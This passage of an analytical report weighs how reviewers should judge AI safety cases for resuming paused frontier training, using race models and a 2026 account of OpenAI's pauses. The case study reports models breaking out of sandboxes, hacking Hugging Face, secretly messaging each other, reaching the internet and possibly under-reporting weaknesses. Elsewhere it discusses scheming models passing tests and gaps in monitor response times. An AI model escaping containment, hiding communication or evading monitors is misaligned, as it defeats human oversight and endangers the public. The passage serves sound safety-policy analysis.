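The remaining response is to withhold approval. NRC staff are likely to reject a plant's risk analysis if it leaves out something relevant without good reason. The developer would stay paused, and the reviewer would not have to guess the size of the unlisted risk. But waiting does not by itself uncover hazards, and it leaves older models in use, with undiscovered faults of their own. The reviewer should therefore specify what would change the decision, such as an outside team spending two months looking for routes to catastrophe and finding no new type of route in the last four weeks.

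If people could repair the worst plausible harm, a small step is usually the best of the five because it reveals the most. If they couldn't, independent safeguards have to come first, and a reviewer who can't establish that the safeguards are independent should withhold approval.

### The precautionary argument

The precautionary argument supports that refusal. If an activity could do irreversible harm on an enormous scale, ignorance should count against whoever wants to proceed. The developer can't answer critics by pointing out that nobody has described the unknown failure. Wrongly withholding approval delays the developer, loses it money, and makes the public wait longer for any benefits, but a reviewer who wrongly grants approval may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

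One objection to requiring proof that a system has no unidentified failure modes is that nobody can ever exclude unknown risk. Testing cannot prove that a vaccine, a bridge or a software update has no such failure modes, so the requirement would bar everything. It would also bar the pause, because nobody can prove that delay has no unforeseen harms. Some harms from delay are irreversible, such as the death of someone whose disease a better model might have helped to cure.

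This defeats any rule that demands proof of zero unknown risk, but not one that asks for more assurance when the worst outcome is larger, recovery is less likely and there is less relevant experience. A new bridge would need less assurance under such a rule, because it resembles thousands of others and its collapse would not end civilisation. Benjamin and colleagues' figures support taking experience into account, since the unlisted risk ranged from almost nothing for a rocket based on an older design to nine times the listed risk for one built in a hurry.

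Nuclear regulators already license reactors while admitting that their analyses are incomplete, and they ask for more assurance as the estimated risk approaches the limit. Drouin and colleagues describe a fairly light review when the estimate is at most a tenth of the limit. When it is near the limit, such as just under 1 in 10,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000, NRC staff expect compensating measures and would probably audit the analysis. If the estimate is well over the limit, they normally refuse a proposed change unless it makes the plant safer overall.

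The paused developer has little relevant experience, and its worst outcome could be irreversible and affect everyone. Even the moderate version of the argument therefore justifies requiring safeguards that do not depend on the developer's list of hazards. It would not justify requiring them of a hospital that wants to sort its letters with a model already in wide use. A precautionary reviewer has to say what evidence would be enough. If the reviewer can think of none, the objection is to the activity itself, and improving the safety case will not resolve it.

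### What the written verdict should disclose

A reviewer's verdict should include more than the word "approved", so that readers can see how the reviewer dealt with unlisted hazards. The reviewer should state whether the risk figure covers only listed hazards, and give the size and source of any allowance for others. Drouin and colleagues expect a plant's operator to explain why any part of its analysis is missing. The reviewer of an AI safety case can also explain omissions, separating hazards that somebody judged negligible from those that nobody knows how to analyse.

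Nobody can list unknown hazards, but the reviewer can describe who searched for them, for how long, how they sorted what they found, when they last found a new type of hazard, and how the system has changed since. For each important assumption about the setting, the reviewer should state in the verdict who checked it and how. "The sandbox has no internet access" is much weaker than "two outside engineers spent a day inside the sandbox trying to reach the internet and failed".

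A verdict on the running example might read:

> The estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year covers only the 14 listed hazards. A reasonable allowance for unlisted hazards raises it to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit. The search team found its last new type of failure nine days ago. Two of the three monitors use the same model, so they count as one in this verdict. Outside engineers tested the sandbox on Monday and found no route to the internet. The developer may not resume the full run. It may train for 14 days with a twentieth of the planned computing power, although nobody has shown that the risk during that time is within the limit. This permission ends immediately if anyone finds another new type of failure.

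That decision could be reasonable if people could recover from the worst plausible outcome. If that outcome is extinction, the recent discovery and the shared monitors are good reasons to refuse the 14 days as well.

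## Whether close rivals should lower the standard

A reviewer who refuses to let training resume normally treats the pause as the safe option. The paused developer may object that a less careful rival is close behind and will build a more dangerous system first if the pause goes on. Under an absolute standard, the developer must still show that the risk of resuming is below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, whatever its rivals do. Under a relative standard, it must show only that resuming is no more dangerous than continuing to wait.

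Both standards are appealing. A person's claim not to be endangered doesn't seem weaker because someone else might endanger them too. But if a fixed limit stops a careful developer while a careless one takes the lead, everyone may be in more danger.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

A relative standard depends on marginal risk, which Ziosi and colleagues define as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. The idea is older than frontier AI. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which allows a new system to introduce no more risk than the state of the art.

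Railways change slowly enough to provide a fairly steady baseline. AI developers choose among several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose the annual chance of a certain attack is 1 in 100,000 without AI, 5 in 100,000 with the developer's previous model in use, and 9 in 100,000 with a rival's current model in use. A new model would raise it to 10 in 100,000. The developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 9, 5 or 1 in 100,000, depending on the baseline.

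Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk rises unnoticed because each developer compares itself with a baseline that is also rising. If every new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, 24 releases can increase the risk almost tenfold without any developer breaking the rule. Comparing models with competitors' may make this worse and give everyone a false sense of safety.

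At least one leading company, Google DeepMind, has written this comparison into its policy. Version 3.0 of its framework allows the company to justify a decision to deploy by citing marginal risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for defining its risk tolerance for this reason.

Marginal risk is most useful when the baseline already exists and nobody can remove it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If such a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, withholding it protects almost nobody. But the framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't compare models with these baselines systematically, and that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm may follow. It also recommends lighter measures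 for models well below the frontier, so as the frontier advances, a model that once needed the strictest checks could qualify for the lightest even though it is just as capable.

The paused developer has a harder problem, because its baseline is a forecast of what a rival will do during the pause.

### When waiting is safer

Suppose that resuming now carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and that waiting to improve the safeguards would cut this to 1%. If a rival overtakes the developer in the meantime, the risk is 5%. These figures are invented. If q is the chance of being overtaken, the risk of waiting is

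(1 − q) × 0.01 + q × 0.05 = 0.01 + 0.04q.

This is below 0.02, making waiting safer, only if the chance of being overtaken (q) is below 25%.

The calculation assumes that a developer that resumes now can't be overtaken, and that a rival's 5% risk replaces the developer's risk instead of adding to it. It also assumes that all the figures cover the same catastrophe over the same period, that the rival's plans don't depend on what the developer does, and that getting AI's benefits sooner has no value. The table keeps these assumptions and varies only the rival's risk.

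| Risk if the rival overtakes | Waiting is safer if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 11% | 10% |
| 21% | 5% |

Competition gives a developer a safety reason to resume only if the rival is more dangerous than the developer would be today. Most companies probably believe they are more careful than their rivals, but if two companies each put their own risk at 2% and the other's at 5%, at least one of them is wrong.

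The rival may overtake the developer even if the developer resumes. If the chance of that were 20%, the risk of resuming would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%, and waiting would be safer as long as the chance of being overtaken while waiting was below 40%. The developer therefore has to show how much waiting increases the chance of being overtaken, not just that a rival exists.

A pause by the leader can also slow rivals that copy its work. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. According to the paper, American companies also could not yet stop a determined state from stealing their models,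 so racing ahead might give a rival the same abilities almost at once. On these estimates, the United States is much less likely to be overtaken during a pause of a few months than during one of several years.

An absolute limit would forbid resuming in all these cases. A 2% risk spread evenly over ten years is still about 1 in 500 a year, 20 times the developer's limit. Enforcing the limit is easy to defend when the chance of being overtaken is 10%. But when the chance is 90%, waiting carries a 4.6% risk, more than double the risk of resuming. A reviewer can rarely tell these situations apart with confidence, and a developer that wants to resume benefits from overestimating both the speed and the recklessness of its rival.

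### Why companies may never meet the absolute standard

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research argued that companies were unlikely to meet a strict absolute standard if AI advanced quickly. By a high-assurance safety case, Greenblatt meant roughly one showing that a company's activities had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. The paused developer would reach that total after about 25 years at its annual limit. Greenblatt put companies' chance of producing such a case at under 20% if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work that can be done remotely.

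One obstacle is theft. The company would probably need to protect its model against the most capable states' highest-priority operations, and RAND described that level of security as not currently possible. The other obstacle is scheming. Even if every kind of evidence turned out well, which Greenblatt thought only about 15% likely, the remaining chance that the model was scheming might be around 3%. The company would then need a further argument strong enough to reduce the risk about twelvefold. Greenblatt saw roughly a 40% chance that control measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, could not achieve even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive.

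Greenblatt also argued that a model can probably be safe without anyone being able to prove it. If 100 companies are in the same position, 80 with honest models and 20 with scheming ones, and the schemers behave well in every test, then all 100 see the same results. Each can claim only 80% confidence that its model is honest, so none can make a high-assurance case, even though 80 of the models are safe. To cut the chance of scheming from 20% to 0.25%, a company would need evidence about 100 times more likely to come from an honest model than from a scheming one, and a scheming model would try to produce the same evidence. The company must then present its argument so that an auditor can check it, which is harder than privately convincing one expert.

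AI systems could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt optimistically estimated that they might add the equivalent of six years of work, but about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety case to show that they weren't sabotaging the research.

Greenblatt expected companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case, because waiting for one could take many years and they would lose their place at the frontier. Greenblatt also thought a notably more responsible company often shouldn't wait, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that a leading company will stop for a few months, but is weak evidence that one would stop for years.

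Defenders of safety cases reply that requiring them of every company would change the competition that makes a long pause so damaging. Companies would have to invest in safety research to continue development, and none would fall behind its rivals by waiting for the evidence. Greenblatt accepted that someone much more optimistic about regulation could reach a different conclusion. Others think even a safety case that falls short is useful, because it gives researchers, engineers and policymakers a common document to work on.

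A company could also aim for a less demanding case, such as one showing a 5% risk. Greenblatt thought this was more feasible but doubted it would change companies' decisions much, and preferred research that could produce clear evidence of danger.

Greenblatt's argument is a strong reason to expect companies to miss an absolute limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is too strict. If a company can't tell whether its model is scheming, the public faces the same danger whether or not anyone could have gathered better evidence in time.

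### One developer's restraint and a common rule

The AI Futures Project proposes a risk limit that openly takes rivals into account. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the existential risk from each American company's work over a coming period. The government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. It would set the cap at the level of risk the United States could achieve alone, then tighten it if China also regulated and relax it if China accelerated.

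The group supposes, "for the sake of example", that AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If development ran at full speed, the chance of irreversible AI takeover during this period would be 75%. If development were capped and externally assessed, the risk would fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. These figures are assumptions in a scenario, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe.

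With three companies, the group calculates an average risk of about 1% per company per month. That is roughly 11% a year, more than 1,000 times the paused developer's limit. A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk, which depends on how long the period lasts. Three companies at 1% a month reach a combined 40% after about 17 months, but they would reach 60% if the cap slowed progress enough to extend the period to 30 months.

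Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this scenario as an economic race. Each of three developers chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A developer that devotes more finishes sooner but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the developer that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half the industry's value.

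The three developers race because each bears, and counts, only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and because each hopes to take the prize from its rivals. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, which is close to probability when the risk is small. If one rule bound all three, another month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction in danger of at least 0.25 percentage points. Ignoring the danger to others triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5, so a racing developer would accept the delay only for a reduction of about 8.3 points.

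| Who slows down | Share of computing power spent on more capable AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at all three | 75% |
| One developer | 0.06% at one, 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three, with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

If only one developer follows the rule, risk falls just 27% as much as it would if all three did, mainly because the other two developers are still sources of danger. Gan's figures imply a risk of about 61% if those two did not react. They do slow down a little, because they have less to gain from speed once a competitor has almost dropped out.

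These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan takes the 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the three companies from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they would choose this share. The model therefore can't show that real developers race this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the developers choose that share.

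Gan's results support a common rule, but not the claim that a careful developer makes everyone less safe by waiting. All three developers are equally dangerous in the model, and one developer's restraint lowers the total risk in every case Gan reports. A fall from 75% to 57% is a large benefit, even if a common rule would achieve far more. The waiting calculation gives a different result only on the assumption that a rival is more dangerous. Gan leaves out foreign developers, so the model can't show whether such a rival exists.

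Better safeguards may not replace a limit on speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk under racing only to about 54%, because the developers respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed, to do little to slow them.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

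Waiting also delays AI's benefits, which the 25% calculation leaves out. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much existential risk those benefits could justify for society as a whole. In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year also carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. People should keep using AI until

v = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so v starts at around 6. Since g / δ is 10, the gamble is worth taking at first. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until it reaches 10 and they should stop.

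How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2 or more, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, and society should stop at once in all three cases. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

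The main exception is AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does, so they can justify a much larger risk. Poorer people may also accept more risk than richer people because they gain more from higher consumption.

Discounting, or giving less weight to benefits and harms the later they come, can matter just as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that with enough discounting, the immediate gains from faster growth may outweigh even certain extinction later. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about how much risk to take because they discount the future differently.

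By Jones's formula, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would be worth taking for extra growth of just 0.06% a year. But his simple model leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. In a pause, society loses only the gains from having AI sooner, and it loses less if the pause is shorter. Jones also weighs everyone's gains against everyone's losses, whereas a company that resumes keeps much of the profit and exposes everyone to the danger.

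Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), supports spending much more on safety. It estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of its scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

### If every developer makes the same exception

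Suppose two developers each face a 2% risk if they resume now and a 1% risk if they wait. The combined risk is about 2% if both wait and about 4% if both resume. Yet each may resume because it expects the other to, and both expectations then prove correct. Koessler and colleagues raise the objection to relative standards that a company may act recklessly because it expects its rivals to do so.

The chance of being overtaken while waiting depends partly on whether rivals are making the same calculation, but the waiting calculation treats that chance as fixed. If each developer could verify that the other was waiting, the chance would drop sharply, and waiting would be safer for both. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by all companies could let them slow down together in small steps, but warns that if any one company stopped cooperating, all of them could return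 to racing.

A developer could reply that it can make an exception to the standard without lowering it. It would publish the absolute risk, admit that this exceeds the limit, and explain why it believes waiting would be worse. Anthropic's policy already requires something similar for significant risks, although the Future of Life Institute wants the company to restore the pause commitments that version 3.0 removed. *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a forum post, goes further and argues that AI companies should begin every major safety proposal by calling it "a frighteningly risky plan", and should campaign for global rules that would make the plan unnecessary. If companies hide how dangerous their plans are, governments have less reason to agree on such rules.

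Publishing the exception answers part of the objection. If the paused developer reports a 2% risk against a limit of 1 in 10,000, nobody can mistake the exception for a finding that the system is safe, and a rise to 3% next year will be visible. Rivals can also dispute the claim that they are more dangerous. But publishing a risk doesn't reduce it, and a company that expects a public outcry over 2% has a reason to report a lower figure. If every developer publishes an exception and resumes, the combined risk is still 4%.

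A rival's progress can therefore be a reason to take a risk, but it is never evidence that the risk is small. The safety case should assess the risk against the absolute limit. The developer should argue for any exception separately, let others challenge its estimates of the rival's risk and the chance of being overtaken, and state in advance what would end the exception. In the original example, a verified pause by the rival could bring the chance of being overtaken below 25%, and the developer would then have to stop again.

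## How OpenAI decided when to resume training in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier training twice in 2026, in the summer and in September, and each time it decided for itself when to resume. Its documents set out the conditions for resuming and some of the evidence, so they show what one leading company treated as enough assurance.

### The Hugging Face incident and the summer pause

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that models had been able to exchange messages with one another for months during training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the Hugging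 Face incident.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate warning the company had that month, from a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) is the fullest account of the summer pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for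 two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and product work for customers. But it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no start date.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the July breach to another unreleased model, not Astra. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

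OpenAI's evidence about Astra was preliminary, but the company applied its strictest security requirements. Some Astra training and testing already met them, but a significant amount did not and stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

The company also changed its monitoring, which had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity each time it generates a token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore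 keep running for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

### The September incident and the autumn pause

OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August and a post about Astra's safeguards on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Security* news page. The next incident came on 20 September. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

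About a week later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its newest models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that the company cited a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. The pause also covered internal use, since KSL reports that both reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models had resumed by 23 October, less than five weeks after the incident.

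OpenAI's conditions for restarting differed from one type of work to another.

| What stopped | What OpenAI said would allow it to resume | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | A review of each type of work | Some work resumed under new controls, and some needed further changes |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | No condition stated in the August account | The pause lasted two weeks |
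| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Tests of the safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | A move to environments that met them | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Training and internal use of the most advanced models in the autumn | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | Both had resumed by 23 October |

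None of these conditions specifies how much evidence would be enough. The two-week pause is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI's account describes it in the past tense and gives no test that the company had to pass before ending it. The autumn condition was public before the restart, but it depended on the company's own confidence. An outsider could ask which safeguards OpenAI had added, but couldn't show that the company lacked confidence in them.

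The September incident is evidence about how good the earlier decision was. In August, OpenAI described network controls designed to stop a single compromised program from reaching the internet without authorisation. A month later, a configuration error let a research model reach the internet without authorisation. The incident shows that some frontier research was running in an environment whose isolation nobody had checked well enough. It doesn't prove that the design had failed, because OpenAI had only begun to introduce the controls and a configuration error is different from a compromised program.

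### The September guidelines

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for training safety cases and described full safety cases as an aspiration. It said the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. The company was already introducing the guidelines internally, according to 卜, and expected to keep revising them.

The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, staff and automated systems check the training data and the graders that score the model's behaviour. AI agents look for faulty training tasks that let a model score highly without doing what its developers intended. The team must also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.

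For containment, OpenAI requires several layers of protection around the sandbox and the research systems that host it, and continuous attempts to break through them. The company must also keep records of its models' actions that nobody can alter. Such records would have helped investigators in the summer, when they had to work out what models had been doing for months. The monitoring system must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff must respond to each high-priority alert by a deadline.

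The dissenting report on each case must include an independent risk assessment. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist are among the senior leaders who can each veto the run.

The vetoes add more protection when the leaders judge the case independently. Suppose a case has a serious flaw and each of three leaders has a 50% chance of noticing it. All three would miss it one time in eight if they judged independently, but half the time if they relied on the same briefing and overlooked the same things. A research leader may also be responsible for the run under review. OpenAI tries to correct for this by making senior research leaders answerable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

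Even after the leaders approve a run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline. The company must also have a plan to immediately pause every affected run when someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness. This treats the problem as a defeater, and the affected runs stay paused until the doubt is resolved.

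An employee can prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging the alert, which takes far less time than finding out what the model did. Under the August procedure, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false. This partly solves the problem, but it relies on staff being willing to interrupt an expensive run.

After a serious incident, researchers have to look for the cause in the training process. They might repeat part of the training with one element removed, or rerun the model from the same point many times to see how often the behaviour returns. They should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, in case it wrote another model's training data or graded that model's work. Employees can request the original records. OpenAI must tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and once an investigation ends, it has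 to publish the findings and the changes it made.

### No numerical limit or outside approval

Neither 卜's detailed account of the guidelines nor OpenAI's August account includes a limit on the probability of catastrophe, a required level of confidence or a requirement for approval from outside the company. The figures in OpenAI's account are for response times and the cost of monitoring, and the *Preparedness Framework* gives no number for "sufficiently minimize".

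Two leaders could therefore approve the same run while assuming very different levels of risk, or agree on the risk but disagree about how likely the argument was to be wrong. The dissenting report would be a natural place to show these differences, because its author has to assess the risk independently. This would work only if the author and the training team express their assessments in comparable terms.

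Leaving the number out is defensible. OpenAI could not have shown that its risk was below 1 in 10,000, and a figure that nobody could support might have made the safety case look stronger than it was. A reviewer can at least check whether someone answered an alert on time or replied to the dissenting report. These checks can establish that the company followed its procedure, but not how much risk remained when it did.

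Outsiders have some access, though none of it gives them a veto. OpenAI must open the safety case to oversight bodies such as its Safety and Security Committee, and must let auditors see enough to verify the argument. The site that published 卜's account had also reported on 23 September that OpenAI would let outside organisations assess the safety of models during training.

### The evidence for the October restart

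OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had built offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models and surrounded them with several layers of isolation. It then used its strongest models, with large amounts of computing power, to attack the boundaries. The models found ways out of strengthened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the hardware it runs on. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

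These findings closely match the known failures. Models had escaped a test environment in July, exchanged messages for months during training and reached the internet in September. OpenAI repaired the faults behind these incidents and also searched for more examples of each failure. Barring internet access altogether is a stronger measure still, because it can stop an escape even if nobody foresaw its first steps.

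This is mainly what Buhl and colleagues call a control argument, since it relies on safeguards. In August, OpenAI had also wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run, and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The October account, however, focuses on containment. Stronger containment may justify "confidence in additional safeguards", but it doesn't show that a model has stopped looking for ways around them.

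The evidence also bears more directly on training inside an offline environment than on internal use, the other half of the restart. A model in internal use may have access that a sandbox would block, so OpenAI would need to rely much more on alignment tests and on monitors that can interrupt the model. A safety case for the restart should treat training and internal use separately, even if OpenAI announces both on the same day.

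Further details of the safeguards came out on 18 November, almost four weeks after the restart. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. The automatic stop is a clear improvement on giving staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm. For other kinds of incident, the 35-second limit matters less than it seems to, because it doesn't cover the time before someone gives the instruction.

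### What the evidence can show about unknown failures

The attacking models found weaknesses that OpenAI had not identified, which is much better evidence than a review that only confirmed the existing list. But if a search is still finding new weaknesses, more may remain. To judge how many, a reviewer would need to know how long the models attacked the repaired environment without finding another new kind of weakness.

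BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software at the same time. A company can inspect its own configuration thoroughly and still depend on outside software with undiscovered faults. Multiple layers of isolation protect against such faults only if one faulty program doesn't weaken several layers at once.

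Using AI models as attackers has its own limits. Resuming training is meant to produce a more capable model, which might find a route that its predecessors missed. An attacking model might also fail to report what it finds. The discoveries OpenAI published show that its models reported some weaknesses, but not that they reported all of them. Human attackers and physical separation from the internet would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the models' honesty.

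A quiet period after the restart would provide little reassurance at first. Suppose that serious incidents happen at random about once every two months, roughly the gap between July and September. Even if the new safeguards made no difference, OpenAI would have about a 50% chance of getting through the next six weeks without an incident. After six months without one, the chance would fall to

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05,

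so an observer could reject the idea that nothing had improved with 95% confidence. This assumes that OpenAI notices each incident as it happens, although it had missed the message exchange for months. Six quiet months would also be evidence about sandbox failures only. They would say almost nothing about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's reasons and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI justified slowing down by arguing that developing and testing a model internally becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow, so monitoring, alignment and security have to stay ahead of those abilities. This means a developer can't assume the period before release is safe merely because the public has no access to the model.

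OpenAI estimated that monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of the model use being monitored, and it reported great cost and delays to research. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power OpenAI had used to investigate the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's account that pausing also put it at a competitive disadvantage, which was one of its arguments for thresholds that would apply to the whole industry. These burdens are evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but a reviewer can't use them to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient.

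Anthropic held that its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that were right, a pause would have delayed Anthropic without removing a comparable danger. A company shouldn't have to pause because a rival has a problem that its own models don't share.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests made this hard to accept without further evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity testing. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals don't show which company's models were safer, since they depend on how heavily the institute tested each one.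 The test failures do show that Anthropic's safeguards had not reliably prevented unauthorised actions, though they don't prove that its training was unsafe. Anthropic therefore needed to explain why the same models would behave better, or be better contained, during training.

### Doubts about the speed and the oversight

Mowshowitz welcomed the August pause but cautioned that the details and follow-through would matter, according to the technology site tbreak. Others doubted that a short pause could solve the problem. Dan Shipper, head of the media and software company Every, told Axios that AI researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought.

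That is a good reason to question the two weeks. When a failure has gone unnoticed for months, the company has to repair the sandbox, examine months of old records, and find out why its monitors missed the failure. Two weeks might be enough for some of that work, particularly with AI models helping. But the date engineers finish their repairs is a poor guide to when the investigation has gone far enough. The autumn restart is easier to defend on this point because OpenAI published the results of its attacks on the new environment.

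In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project in late November, Westover (2026) criticized the wider idea of using safety cases to decide when AI development may continue. Westover argued that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies could receive approval to continue dangerously. Westover also objected that a rule against dangerous deployments might stop companies too late and would miss dangers such as the theft of research.

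OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of the objection about timing because they apply to training as well as to finished models. The objection about judgment applies to them more strongly, because OpenAI's leaders can approve a run without any outsider's consent, whereas in the version Westover criticised, outside auditors could make the company halt if they found a case unconvincing. The guidelines are a weak basis for telling the public that a run is safe, but they may still be worth having because a written case and a written dissent give later investigators something to check.

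The main check on those leaders is the Safety and Security Committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees that decision. The September guidelines give the committee access to safety cases, but 卜's account does not list it among those who can veto a run.

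Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring on terms that placed the committee under the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. It is less clear whether the committee could also stop a training run. At the time, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control over the business illusory, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

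OpenAI could have used the two pauses to answer that criticism, but its August account does not mention the committee. A short public statement from the committee's members would have helped, explaining what evidence they had seen, whether they agreed with the restart and what would have led them to oppose it. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the committee tested the decision or was only told about it.

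## Who should set the standard during a voluntary pause

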